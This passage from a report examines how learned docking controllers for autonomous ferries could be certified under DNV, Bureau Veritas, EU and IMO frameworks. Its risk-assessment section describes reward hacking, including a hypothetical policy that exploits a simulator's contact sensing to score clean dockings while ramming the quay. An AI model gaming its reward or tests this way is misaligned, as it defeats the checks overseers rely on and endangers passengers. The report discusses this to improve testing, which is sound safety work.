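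The aim is for an autonomous ship to be at least as safe as a conventional one. Jørgensen notes that people often cause incidents on conventional ships but also keep small incidents from becoming catastrophes. This complicates the comparison, because accident statistics record crews' mistakes but not the accidents they prevented. If the masters of a conventional ferry bump the quay twice a year and avert one serious accident, a controller that bumps the quay once a year and averts nothing would look safer in the statistics.

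### Qualifying the vessel and the controller

DNV examines the whole vessel in a process called concept qualification. DNV's *Autoremote vessels* recommends it for concepts that challenge existing regulations and therefore need the Administration's explicit approval. DNV assesses the ConOps, then the safety, design and maintenance philosophies (the principles behind the developers' choices), the strategy for verification and validation, and the test reports. The MASS Code calls for much the same things, since both follow the IMO's 2013 circular. When a project does not involve a flag state, as can happen with small craft, DNV compares the vessel's safety with that of other craft of the same size and use.

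System qualification covers a single technology, such as the docking controller. The developers have to show that it can safely perform its defined functions, and DNV also considers its performance, reliability, availability and maintainability. According to DNV's *Autoremote systems*, a company can qualify a system as part of one vessel's concept qualification, which may lead to a product certificate, or independently of any vessel, which may lead to type approval.

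Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work for DNV, count the reuse of qualified technology among the advantages of the AROS framework. It is less clear what the makers of a learned controller could reuse. To adapt the simple controller from the first section to a heavier ferry, a manufacturer enters the new mass and recomputes *d*. The network's 166,000 numbers fit one hull, one set of thrusters and two quays, so a different ferry would probably need a new network. Only the training program, the test procedure and parts of the simulator would carry over. Type approval of these would in effect approve a way of working, and DNV's AI practice expressly excludes assuring an organisation's work processes. The developers would do better to qualify the controller for this one ferry first.

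DNV can also evaluate the safety of a pilot phase before the design is final. Jørgensen says this is because some suppliers don't know what they are going to do "until they have tried and failed a bit". This suits reinforcement learning quite well, because the policy can fail thousands of times in the simulator without doing any harm, and the pilot phase then shows where the harbour differs from the simulator.

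### Machine learning in the ship rules

In *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth et al., 2022), researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and the equipment maker Kongsberg Seatex examined how an AI system could get this kind of approval. They found that the guidelines of the time, including DNV's, did not address AI in detail. DNV also had a document on data-driven models, but the researchers wrote that it was not linked to the approval process for autonomous ships.

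The guideline's scope at the time helps explain the gap. DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021) covers four concepts: a navigator on board with decision support, a navigator on shore, an engineer on shore with help from the crew, and an engineer on shore without it. A person keeps watch in all four. The AROS notations go further and include modes for supervised and full autonomy. However, DNV's public summaries of the notations and the 2024 guideline do not mention machine learning, or explain how much a simulated trial counts or what happens to an approval when the software changes. The rules themselves may contain more detail. But Vogler and colleagues acknowledge that the industry still needs more detailed quantitative performance metrics and standardised test methods, and it would be hard to write an acceptance test for a neural network without them.

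DNV's engineers rely on simulation in practice. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026), a collaboration with DNV, states that assuring complex maritime software increasingly depends on simulation.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers the kind of failure that matters most here. It concerns harm that occurs when nothing has broken, because the system's specification or performance was inadequate. One example is a network that misjudges an unfamiliar quay. Neurohr and colleagues consider the idea highly relevant to automated systems beyond road vehicles.

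### What DNV-RP-0671 asks for

DNV's AI practice, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), provides at least half of the bridge that Murray and colleagues were looking for. It sets out how to develop requirements for a particular system and show that the system meets them throughout its life. DNV takes its definition of assurance from an ISO standard. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025) presents this definition as having good reason to be confident that a system does, or will do, what somebody claims. The work therefore begins with a claim, such as "the ferry docks safely", and DNV expects the developers to justify it.

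Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of the practice, lists six principles. Stakeholder focus means finding out whom the system affects and what matters to them. For the ferry, those affected include kayakers who will never board it. Evidence-based argumentation means writing down how the evidence supports each claim, so that others can check the reasoning. The systems approach means studying the network together with the thrusters, the crew and the harbour, because a network that does well by itself can still dock badly with a slow thruster. The risk-based approach concentrates effort where knowledge is weak and the possible harm is large. Modularity lets each company assure its own part. The lifecycle perspective requires the developers to keep doing all this after the ferry enters service.

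DNV also asks how much *agency* an AI component has, meaning roughly how much authority it has and how far it acts without human supervision. Reducing agency does not always reduce risk. If the ferry's developers limited the network to 30% of full thrust, it could never drive the ferry hard into the quay, but it also could not brake against a strong gust.

DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes a four-step process. Developers describe the system and the initial claims about it, plan how to support those claims, gather the evidence, and evaluate whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, they change the system or collect more evidence.

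Companion practices cover the parts of such a system. DNV-RP-0510, on data-driven algorithms and models, is relevant to the network itself. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, also links the AI practice to documents on data quality, sensor systems and digital twins (computer models that mirror a particular physical object). The ferry's developers could use these for the logged wind data, the positioning equipment and a simulator kept matched to the real ferry.

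### A docking claim, from the top down

DNV's researchers tried this method on a real design for an autonomous passenger ferry. They first attempted a single argument that the ferry navigates safely. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) reports that this was not practically possible, because the argument needed too many steps with too many dependencies and the companies involved did not necessarily want to share all the details with each other.

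*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) splits the assurance argument into *contracts*, an idea from software engineering. A contract consists of a guarantee and a set of assumptions, and a component satisfies it if the guarantee holds whenever all the assumptions do. In the paper, the ferry guarantees a safe minimum distance from obstacles. The component that plans its motion is responsible for keeping this distance, on the assumption that the sensors report obstacles accurately enough and that the positioning system moves the ferry where it is told to. Each assumption has to match a guarantee by another component, the operator or the surroundings. Analysts can then examine a contract by asking how its guarantee could fail even though all its assumptions are true. For a link between two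 contracts, they ask how an assumption in one could be false even though the guarantee it relies on in the other is true.

That project dealt with collision avoidance during the crossing, but the same pattern works for docking. Suppose the top claim is that, within the docking controller's ODD, the ferry touches the quay at no more than 0.20 metres per second in at least 9,999 of 10,000 dockings. The claim needs a rate because no amount of testing can show that something never happens, and McGeorge and Glomsrud likewise want a guarantee to state its own uncertainty. The developers might divide it as follows (all the figures are invented):

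| Supporting claim | Who supports it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At contact, the speed reported to the network is at most 0.12 m/s | Controller developers | 60,000 simulated dockings and 1,000 real ones, all without a faster contact |
| That speed was accurate to within 0.03 m/s when measured | Sensor supplier | Comparison with a more precise instrument at both quays |
| The measurement is at most one second old | System integrator | Timestamps from trials with the computer under full load |
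| The ferry gains at most 0.04 m/s in one second | Naval architect | Calculation from the ferry's mass, thrust limits and wind area, checked against trial logs |
| The thrusters deliver the commanded force to within 10% | Thruster supplier | Pull tests at the quay |
| The controller hands over when a measured ODD limit is exceeded | System integrator | Simulated wind above the limit and a failed wind sensor |

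The first four claims limit the true contact speed to 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.19 metres per second, just inside the target. If the sensor supplier can only promise an accuracy of 0.05 instead of 0.03, the total becomes 0.21 and the top claim fails, although the network is as good as before. The parties then have to negotiate whether to buy a better sensor, train the network to dock more slowly, or ask the Administration to accept a harder contact.

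The figure of 60,000 simulated dockings comes from the permitted failure rate. The top claim allows one failure in 10,000 dockings. If the developers reserve half of that for the network, it may fail once in 20,000 dockings, and 60,000 independent trials without a failure support that limit with 95% confidence. The other claims share the remaining half. Adding the failure rates is safe even if the failures are connected, because the chance that at least one claim fails is never more than the sum.

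The evidence in the first row differs in quality from the rest. Glomsrud and colleagues distinguish observations of a component's behaviour, insight into how it works inside, and circumstantial evidence about the competence of the organisation that made it. An engineer can open up a thruster and explain why it delivers the force it does. The network's developers have plenty of observations and some circumstantial evidence, but little insight. They could depend less on the network by adding a safety filter, a separate program that checks each command and replaces any that would bring the ferry in too fast. The first claim would then depend on the filter, whose rules a reviewer could read, and the network would only have to dock often enough to keep the service running. But the filter would still rely on the same speed measurement, so most of the other rows would remain.

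Glomsrud and colleagues also argue that a contract's guarantee should determine what the tests measure, and that its assumptions should determine what the simulator has to reproduce. If the first claim assumes a speed error of up to 0.03 metres per second, a simulator that feeds the network perfect readings tests an easier problem than the one in the contract. They say that methods for deriving the range of tests, the pass criteria and the simulator's requirements from a contract are still being researched. Their paper presents contracts and the evidence they require, but no test results for the ferry.

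Trials that deliberately search for failures are also worth running alongside random ones. Haugen (2025) points out in *Building Confidence* that sometimes the only way to justify a claim is to look hard for evidence against it and find none. For the ferry, a program could search for the combination of gusts and sensor errors that produces the hardest contact. A thousand such searches that find no failure may be more convincing than another 60,000 ordinary dockings, although nobody can convert them into a failure rate.

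### How long a certificate should last

When it launched the AI practice in October 2023, DNV (2023) argued that its usual form of approval does not suit AI. A conventional certificate normally lasts three to five years, because machinery wears out slowly. An AI-enabled system can change within milliseconds, so each new data point could invalidate the certificate. DNV says such systems need continuous validation rather than "rubber stamps" of fixed validity.

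This is literally true only of a system that keeps learning in service. If the ferry's policy adjusted itself after every docking, the operator would have forty different controllers a day and no evidence for any of them. Murray and colleagues thought it unrealistic to certify a vehicle that learns while it operates, because nobody could show that the changes were safe. But most developers can stop training before the ferry enters service, and the network then stays the same however much data it processes.

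A better argument for continuous assurance is that the conditions a network works under can change even when the network does not. DNV mentions sensors that wear gradually, new ports with unfamiliar objects, and operators who come to rely on the automation in unexpected ways. Any of these can make the old tests irrelevant. DNV therefore wants developers to revisit the assurance case whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence arrives. It proposes connecting the assurance case to the tools that machine-learning teams already use to automate training, release and monitoring.

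Contact speed is a good thing to monitor on the ferry. Suppose it normally averages 0.08 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a worn sensor raises the average to 0.09, one day's forty dockings will probably show it, since random variation would move a daily average by only about 0.003. Waiting for contacts above 0.20 could take months, and an annual survey might miss the change if the operator had replaced the sensor the week before.

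DNV also expects modular assurance to reduce the work of updating a system, because developers can limit new assurance work to the modules that a change affects. If the ferry's developers retrain the network for westerly winds, the sensor comparison and the thruster tests remain valid. Modularity doesn't reduce the testing of the network itself, so the developers still have to repeat all 60,000 simulated dockings. They should also check whether the new policy breaks an undocumented assumption. For example, it might reverse the thrusters twice as often and overheat them.

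In March 2026, DNV published a position paper on the same theme. According to DNV (2026), the paper concludes that established ways of managing risk are already a robust starting point for AI, but that a one-time assessment is not enough. It recommends modelling the whole system, taking a modular approach to risk, linking claims explicitly to evidence, and continuing assurance in service with real-time monitoring. The first three were already in the 2023 practice. The paper puts more emphasis on the fourth, which DNV's online summary of the paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, calls a new paradigm. Neither summary explains who would review a ship's monitoring data or what reading would lead to the ship's approval being suspended. Under the MASS Code, the ferry would still have periodic surveys and a certificate with an expiry date, so its Administration would have to settle both points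 in the approval basis.

### Objections, and DNV's replies

DNV-RP-0671 is a recommended practice, so following it is voluntary, and DNV's public descriptions of the AROS notations do not make it a condition for them. A developer could in principle qualify a learned controller without writing an assurance contract. An article from the World Economic Forum (2023) notes that the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems but has no specific guidelines on how to demonstrate conformity, and it presents the practice as DNV's response to that gap. However, the practice does not give legal advice, so following it does not guarantee compliance. The simplest way to make the practice binding for a particular ship is for the Administration to write it into the approval basis.

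The lack of pass marks is more serious. As Hafver describes it, the practice sets requirements for the assurance process, which then produces the requirements for the AI. An assessor can check whether the ferry's developers chose a contact speed and justified it, but the practice does not specify what that speed should be. McGeorge and Glomsrud accept that different teams could produce different assurance cases for the same system, all of them acceptable. But Vogler and colleagues report that the case-by-case approach used for early autonomous ships led to inconsistent interpretations of what safety required.

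Many industries use safety integrity levels, which prescribe stricter methods for more dangerous functions. DNV researchers McGeorge and Glomsrud reject such schemes for AI because the technology and its uses change too fast for past experience to show that the levels are right. They prefer that assessors judge directly whether the argument is strong and objective. Haugen, also at DNV, adds that no universal threshold determines when a person should accept a claim. He also warns that meeting an international standard may prove little for AI, because standards are supposed to reflect good industry practice, which may not exist yet.

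McGeorge and Glomsrud's history of steamboats only partly supports their argument. From 1816 to 1848, 233 boiler explosions killed 2,562 people. Laws that made owners and captains responsible did not help, because neither knew how to prevent explosions. Accidents fell sharply once engineers understood the cause and the authorities enforced standards based on that knowledge. Premature rules for neural networks might be as useless as those early laws, but mandatory standards did eventually make boilers safer.

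A regulator can also limit harm without understanding how a controller works. KAN's *Safety in AI systems*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, argues that regulation should fix the claims essential for safety, usually those at the top of an assurance case, and leave the details below them open. An Administration could set a maximum contact speed for passenger ferries, and how often ferries may exceed it, while leaving developers free to choose the network, the filter and the tests. Rapid technical change is a good reason not to prescribe how many layers a network should have, but it doesn't affect how hard a ferry can safely hit a quay while passengers are standing. DNV expects rules to become more specific as experience accumulates, according to the programme for its talk *Making autonomous ships safe* at the Autonomous Ship Conference (2025).

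DNV also sells the assurance it recommends. When it launched the AI practices, its chief executive, Remi Eriksen, called the company "uniquely positioned to add value to customers on their AI journeys". If the ferry's developers retrain the network every month, they will update their assurance case sixty times during a five-year certificate, and DNV could charge for reviewing each update. According to DNV, members of its approval team have also advised flag states in the IMO's discussions of the MASS Code. The same team has therefore helped shape the international rules, written DNV's guideline and checked vessels against it. This overlap may simply reflect how few people have the expertise, but it makes independent criticism more valuable.

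DNV's engineer Mariah Kurtinaitis Joukes says that the society has "no desire to push autonomy for the sake of autonomy" and only wants to help customers who choose it to do so safely. But a company can be neutral about autonomy and still profit from recommending more assurance. DNV's method is a better answer to that concern, because DNV offers copies of the practice for free, each company can assure its own part, and outsiders can challenge a written argument more easily than a certificate. McGeorge and Glomsrud also list conflicts of interest among the things that can make an assurance case less objective. They declare no competing interests in their own paper, although both work for DNV and the paper extends a DNV practice.

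An Administration with doubts can ask for the assurance case as well as the certificate, and give it to reviewers who are not paid by DNV or the developers. Suppliers would have to give these reviewers access to their modules, but in DNV's ferry project the companies were not necessarily willing to share every detail even with each other.

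## Guidance written specifically for machine learning

Under DNV's AI practice, developers build an argument for safety and largely choose the evidence for it. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025), from the French classification society Bureau Veritas, is closer to a checklist. It lists eighteen documents that a developer should submit, from a description of the system's purpose to a maintenance plan. NI692 is a guidance note, so it contains recommendations rather than class rules.

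The guidelines do not cover language models, cybersecurity, or the integration of a machine-learning system into a larger system. The last exclusion is a problem for the example ferry, because its docking network only works as part of a chain of sensors, computers and thrusters. The developers could follow every recommendation and still need something like DNV's contracts to show how an error in the speed measurement affects the docking.

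Bureau Veritas divides the work between a *provider*, who develops the system, and a *deployer*, who adapts, operates and supervises it. One company can be both. If a software firm sold the docking controller to a ferry company, the ferry company would have to validate it in real conditions, set the limits for its automatic safeguards and monitor it. A small operator would probably have to hire somebody to do this.

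### From the operating conditions to a trained model

The life cycle begins with a ConOps, an Operational Envelope and an ODD. The MASS Code uses the same terms, but Bureau Veritas applies the Operational Envelope to the machine-learning system, while the IMO applies it to the ship. When the wind rises to 12 metres per second and the crew member takes over, the ferry is in a degraded state under the Code. Under the Bureau Veritas guidelines, the docking system would probably be in a fallback state, because they list switching to manual operation as a fallback plan. Developers who submit documents under both the Code and the guidelines should define the terms separately in each.

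The next stage covers data. Developers should choose training data that represent real operating conditions, record each dataset's source and possible biases, and keep training data out of the test set. In an example record for a navigation system, the developer admits that most of the 50,000 training images were taken in daylight and that another dataset contains few small vessels.

An RL policy has no such dataset, because it generates its own experience in a simulator. The nearest equivalent would be a record of which winds, currents and starting positions the simulator produced, and how often. Bureau Veritas asks developers to document the training environment, but gives no criterion for how closely it should match the real harbour.

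After training the model, the provider evaluates it on eight dimensions: performance, robustness, reproducibility, confidence, security, complexity, explainability and interpretability. For each, the provider chooses a metric, justifies it, proposes a pass mark and reports the score. In the example report, a ship detector should remain at least 85% accurate when testers disturb its inputs. Its average score is 88% and its lowest is 83%. Bureau Veritas comments that values above 85% indicate strong robustness, but doesn't explain whether the average or the lowest score has to reach the mark. This ambiguity would matter on the ferry, where a good average contact speed could hide hard contacts in westerly winds, so the developers should set a limit for each wind direction.

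The disturbance in that test is the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input slightly in whichever direction makes the output worse. The simple docking controller from the first section, *F* = −*kx* − *dv*, shows how it works. If the distance reading can be wrong by up to *e*ₓ and the speed reading by up to *e*ᵥ, the worst possible error in the force is

|Δ*F*| = *ke*ₓ + *de*ᵥ

For a 40-tonne ferry with *k* = 400 newtons per metre, the smallest *d* that prevents an overshoot is 8,000 newton-seconds per metre. Errors of half a metre and 0.03 metres per second can change the force by 200 + 240 = 440 newtons, wherever the ferry is. A neural network's sensitivity varies with the situation, so testers have to repeat the calculation at many points along the approach. Each result is only an estimate of the worst case at that point, and is accurate for small errors.

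Bureau Veritas sets a stricter explainability requirement than the MASS Code, at least on the lenient reading of the Code. It defines explainability as how far people can understand the model's internal logic and decisions, and suggests measuring it with tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. One of the example risk assessments calls for methods that make the model "fully understandable by all operators". No neural network could literally meet that standard, so a developer would have to persuade Bureau Veritas to accept a weaker one, such as the crew being able to predict when the controller will slow down or hand over control.

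### Oversight, validation and monitoring

Bureau Veritas defines five degrees of automation and four of human oversight, and developers should choose a compatible pair. The ferry would be "human supervised", meaning that the software acts without approval but keeps the operator informed, with a "human-on-the-loop", who watches and can intervene. At the lowest degree of oversight, "human-behind-the-loop", nobody monitors or controls the system, and people step in only after an incident. Yet the guidelines also recommend that operators be able to halt or override a system at any time. These provisions are compatible only for systems whose output people are free to ignore, such as the guidelines' example for this degree, a program that predicts maintenance needs.

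The deployer then validates the whole system with trials in real conditions and tests of each operating state and the override. In the example report, the system has to respond to an override within one second, and the slowest response takes 0.95 seconds. The ferry's developers should run this test too, but it covers only a small part of the delay. At 1 metre per second, the ferry travels up to one metre while the system responds, after travelling fifteen metres in the fifteen seconds the crew member needs to notice a problem and take control.

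In service, automatic safeguards should respond when the system leaves its intended domain, when input data are missing or poor, or when a performance score falls outside its limits. The deployer proposes those limits, and Bureau Veritas can reject them. The only example Bureau Veritas provides is that it may find a maximum error rate of 0.3 insufficient, which gives developers little idea of what it would accept.

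The example logs suggest that such scores can miss a failure. During an hour of heavy rain, a navigation system's delay, error rate and confidence all stay within their limits, and all its sensors are active. But two minutes in, radar noise sets off a false collision warning, and the crew switches to manual control. The incident is invented, and the report on it proposes sensible corrections (better filtering and retraining with noisy data), but a developer who copied these three metrics would not detect the failure. Counting how often the crew takes over would have revealed it.

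The provisions on retraining are stricter than the MASS Code's. Every update should go through each stage of the life cycle again, and the deployer should record a new evaluation, validation and risk assessment. But Bureau Veritas requires a new approval only if the change affects the operational context (the ConOps, the Operational Envelope and the ODD). This leaves much the same gap as in the Code. After retraining for westerly winds, the ferry's developers would have to produce new evidence, but Bureau Veritas might not have to review it.

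### A risk assessment for reward hacking

An appendix contains three sets of example risk assessments, on data, on development and operation, and on human factors. The table shows entries from all three:

| Hazard | Cause | Consequences | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative dataset | Training on a small part of the real range of data | Much worse performance in service than in development | Training data similar to real data, with extra examples where needed |
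| Reward hacking | The agent exploits the reward function in unintended ways | High rewards through unintended behaviour, unsafe or inefficient navigation, loss of trust | Review of the reward function, tests in varied scenarios, continuous human supervision |
| Unexpected behaviour | Silent failure | Performance declines and nobody notices | Human supervision and alerts |
| Mishandling | Overconfidence in the system, or difficulty in using it | Wrong actions | Training, and an effective interface |

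The entry on reward hacking is the one most specific to reinforcement learning. How well its mitigations would work depends on the fault in the ferry's policy. A policy that kept the ferry floating offshore would fail the first test scenario, but testers would have to measure speed to catch one that broke the harbour speed limit.

The third fault is harder to find. Suppose the simulator registers contact with the quay only at the bow and stern. The policy could learn to stop the ferry by pressing its side hard against the quay, and the simulator would count every scenario as a clean docking, whatever the weather. A crew member would notice the fault only after the ferry hit the quay on its first real docking. To catch it earlier, the developers would need to test the policy in a second, independently built simulator or against soft fenders on the water, and the example includes neither test.

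The assessments also contain no probabilities. Bureau Veritas wants developers to rate the severity of each risk as low, medium or high "if possible", but none of the examples does so. The assessments are useful as checklists but would not satisfy the IMO's 2013 guidelines.

Reinforcement learning does get several provisions of its own. Developers of RL systems should:

- justify the reward function and protect it against reward hacking
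- describe the states, actions and training environment
- justify the balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones
- install "circuit breakers", which the guidelines do not define but which presumably cut the system off automatically
- set limits on how many novel actions the system may take in one attempt

Several of these provisions seem to be written for systems that keep learning in service. Bureau Veritas says decision-making models are designed to update themselves continuously, and recommends that a qualified expert continuously supervise any RL agent. The ferry's policy does not learn in service, but a literal reading of the guidelines would still require an expert to supervise all forty dockings a day. The developers could reasonably ask Bureau Veritas to apply this provision only during training.

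Most of the guidance concerns perception and prediction. The worked examples mainly cover detecting ships, spotting corrosion, planning routes and forecasting maintenance, and none follows an RL controller from training to operation. A developer of a docking controller would get a good list of topics from NI692 but would have to devise most of the tests.

### Type examination in the European Union

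A manufacturer that sells equipment for EU-flagged ships also has to consider the Marine Equipment Directive. The European Commission lists the equipment the directive covers and the requirements and test standards for each item. Independent organisations called notified bodies check whether a product conforms.

*VerifAI*, by Koch, Stach and colleagues, describes how this works. For a product made in series, a notified body first examines the technical design and a representative sample, a step called type examination (module B). The manufacturer then chooses one of three ways to show that the products it sells match that sample. The notified body can assess quality control throughout production (module D), assess quality control of the finished products (module E), or check the products themselves, one by one or by statistical sampling (module F). For a single unit or a small number, the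 notified body examines each unit individually (module G).

The researchers, from Fraunhofer CML, a German institute for maritime logistics, wrote the study for the German Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency, but it does not represent the agency's views. Based on research up to August 2022, they concluded that none of these modules could be used to certify AI systems based on machine learning. The list of marine equipment had no category for such systems and no procedure for testing them, and the modules' methods were unsuitable. The researchers proposed a new module K for AI.

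The missing test standard is a convincing objection, because a notified body cannot examine a design against requirements that do not exist. The modules themselves are less clearly at fault. Production control should be easier for a trained network than for a pump, because a computer can check in seconds that every copy is identical to the sample. If a suitable test standard existed, a notified body could apply it within module B. But module G would suit a docking controller better, because each ferry would probably need its own docking network.

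According to DNV's *Updated Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1434 amending the MED* (2026), the version of the list in force since 31 August 2026 updates many test standards but adds no new equipment, so this gap remains. For equipment without internationally harmonised requirements, a manufacturer can seek national certification. Germany offers this for equipment that its own law requires to be certified, and other member states must recognise the result if the level of safety complies with their rules. A docking controller would more likely follow a national route like this than the directive.

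### Testing whether it works, and not how

Koch and colleagues propose a procedure for module K that treats the AI as a black box, so it works for any type of model and manufacturers can keep their designs secret. It leaves out explainability, which is almost the opposite of Bureau Veritas' approach. They think a regulator needs to know whether a network's decisions are right, while how it reaches them is something the manufacturer needs to know.

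The manufacturer first divides the system into components that the authority can test separately. For each component, it defines the ODD, the metrics and the pass marks, and describes the training data. The authority then obtains its own test data, which the manufacturer must not have used in development, tests the component across the whole ODD, and checks that it stays inactive outside it. Finally, the authority sets the conditions for a repeat audit, such as a fixed period or a software update. The procedure covers only models that no longer learn.

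The researchers illustrate the procedure with an invented camera system that finds ships and shows their bearings. It must recognise at least 95% of ships and mistake other objects for ships less than 5% of the time. In their sample results, the system recognises 980 of 984 ships and wrongly reports a ship in one of 266 cases, so it passes easily.

These pass marks are very lenient for something that affects safety. If the test images are independent, 59 successes in a row are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a system recognises at least 95% of ships. The camera takes fifteen pictures a second, so a system that judged each one separately and only just met the 5% limit could report a non-existent ship about every one and a half seconds. This is only an illustration, but it shows why an authority needs to know how often a system makes a decision before it can judge an error rate.

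The procedure is harder to apply to a controller. An auditor can label a picture as "ship" or "no ship", but there is no single correct thruster command for a given position and speed. A network can give slightly wrong commands throughout an approach and still dock gently, because each new reading lets it correct the last error. It can also give good commands for five minutes and then brake three seconds too late. The authority would therefore have to judge complete dockings by running the network in a simulator instead of testing it on stored inputs.

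The rule about independent data also needs adapting. The authority would need its own simulator or real trials, because secret weather scenarios would not be enough if it ran them in the manufacturer's simulator. Koch and colleagues mention generating scenarios by simulation, as a research topic at their institute.

Requiring the component to be inactive outside its ODD makes sense for a camera system, because a blank display is safer than a wrong bearing. But a docking controller that switches itself off 20 metres from the quay leaves the ferry drifting, so the authority should check that the controller warns the crew member early and keeps the ferry under control until they take over.

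These limitations are understandable given the products then on the market. The researchers reviewed 18 products from 16 companies, and all used cameras to recognise objects. Still, it would also be valuable for auditors to test controllers with data the manufacturer has never seen. NI692 does not require this; the provider and the deployer run the tests, and the society reviews their reports.

### Marine equipment under the AI Act

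The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, including AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. When the Act was still a draft, Koch and colleagues expected AI in marine equipment to count as high-risk, and manufacturers therefore to need separate assessments of their quality management and technical documentation.

The classification turned out as they expected, but the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to marine equipment. They apply directly only to products in Section A of the Act's first annex. Marine equipment is in Section B, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to it. The most important is Article 105, which requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards under the Marine Equipment Directive. The requirements will therefore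 apply to a manufacturer only when the Commission has written them into a standard for a particular kind of equipment.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps this arrangement for Section B and slightly lengthens the list of articles that apply, which still includes Article 105. According to an online guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law postponed the high-risk obligations for regulated products by twelve months, to August 2028. The delay should make little difference to marine equipment, since most of those obligations do not apply to it directly.

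The EU has also extended this indirect approach to machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the law moved machinery from Section A to Section B because applying both the machinery regulation and the AI Act might have created overlaps. The disadvantage of an indirect approach in shipping is that no technical standard yet exists to carry the requirements. Under NI692, developers should state their system's risk class under the Act. Its example of autonomous navigation is classed as "high risk", a label that so far has few direct legal consequences for marine equipment.

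### The proposal for IMO performance standards

The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization* (2026) is a draft proposal, on behalf of the Commission and all 27 member states, for the IMO to write the missing performance standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment.

The Commission argues that existing IMO rules do not address what makes AI risky, such as training data quality and model design. A system may work well in the situations it was trained on but fail in rare ones, such as extreme weather or an encounter with an unusual type of vessel. The Commission also thinks the MASS Code will not provide sufficient procedures for assessing the reliability, robustness or transparency of AI equipment. Without a common standard, certifying bodies must either turn manufacturers away or approve products on inconsistent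 criteria. The Commission cites DNV's class notations for autonomous ships as an example of a classification society writing its own framework.

Bureau Veritas and DNV had both published validation methods before the January 2026 draft, so the Commission's claim that the industry lacks them is overstated. The methods lack common pass marks, which an international standard could provide only if it contained numbers.

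The draft sets out five areas for the standards to cover:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- human oversight and transparency
- traceability and documentation

These closely match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the IMO adopted similar standards, the Commission could use them for marine equipment and meet its duty under Article 105 at the same time. Manufacturers outside the EU would then work to requirements very similar to the EU's.

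The standards would apply only to AI that performs a safety function in equipment required by the radio and navigation chapters of SOLAS. The examples include radar that classifies objects, electronic charts that warn of grounding, and programs that prioritise distress alerts. All of them detect, plan, warn or advise, and none controls a thruster. The standards might therefore cover the ferry's camera system, but probably not its docking network.

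The three documents compare as follows:

| | Bureau Veritas | Koch and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance note | Research study | Draft proposal for a recommendation |
| Data | Developers document sources, quality and biases | Authority tests with data the manufacturer has not used | Appropriate, reliable and controlled data |
| Explainability | Provider measures and reports it | Left out | Operators can understand the system's behaviour |
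| Human oversight | Override at any time | No test proposed | Operators can monitor and intervene |
| Pass marks | Developers propose, society can reject | Manufacturer proposes, authority reviews | Not yet written |
| Retraining | Repeat the life cycle, with new approval if the operational context changes | Authority decides whether and how much to re-audit | No specific provision |
| Reinforcement learning | Several provisions and one example risk | Described, but not used in the example | Not mentioned |

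The Commission expects no significant extra costs for the industry, because the standards would not require any ship to carry AI and would use the existing type-approval system. That is plausible for shipowners, but manufacturers would have to pay for the additional tests. The Commission also acknowledges that the authorities may need help building expertise in evaluating AI.

The proposal does not seem to have reached the Maritime Safety Committee in time for its May 2026 session. The deadline was 10 February, but the Commission's document is dated 29 July, two months after the session ended. The IMO report on that session discusses eight numbered papers under the work programme, on subjects including pesticides, accident reports and floating nuclear power plants. None proposes standards for AI, and the Committee did not add such work to its programme. It did approve guidelines on maintaining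 the software of navigation and communication equipment.

Under the Commission's timetable, the Committee would have approved the work in May 2026, a subcommittee would have drafted the standards in 2027 and 2028, and the Committee would then have adopted them. The Committee can now take up the proposal at its December 2026 session at the earliest. Even without the delay, the standards would not have been ready before 2028, when the IMO is due to start drafting the mandatory MASS Code.

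## Reinforcement learning for docking, and attempts to explain it

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have studied the Trondheim docking policy discussed in the first section since 2020, when Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained it in simulation for a master's thesis. In later papers, Gjærum and colleagues used it to try out methods for explaining a neural network's decisions. Such explanations could help developers satisfy Bureau Veritas, or an Administration that reads the MASS Code's explainability clause strictly. Before the first of these papers came out, researchers at DNV had already asked whether such explanations also count as evidence of safety.

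### The Trondheim policy

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) describe the policy and its training in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*. The policy brings a ship from up to 400 metres away to a stable position at the berth, but does not moor it. Judging by the hull dimensions in the appendix, the ship is about 76 metres long, much bigger than the example ferry. Each of the two rotating thrusters at the stern can push with up to 100 kilonewtons (kN) or pull with up to 70 kN, at any angle up to 90 degrees to either side. The thruster at the bow pushes sideways with up to 50 kN.

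After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. One lucky batch could make the policy much worse, so PPO limits each update. At the developers' setting of 0.2, there is no training benefit to making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable as before. Rørvik also split the task into easier ones (holding a position, berthing from close by, reaching the berth area from outside the harbour) and used the results as a starting point for the full task.

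The reward has four terms:

- a reward for being close to the berth
- a reward for pointing the right way, once the ship is near the berth
- a penalty for being close to an obstacle, and a much larger one for touching it
- a reward for reducing the distance to the berth

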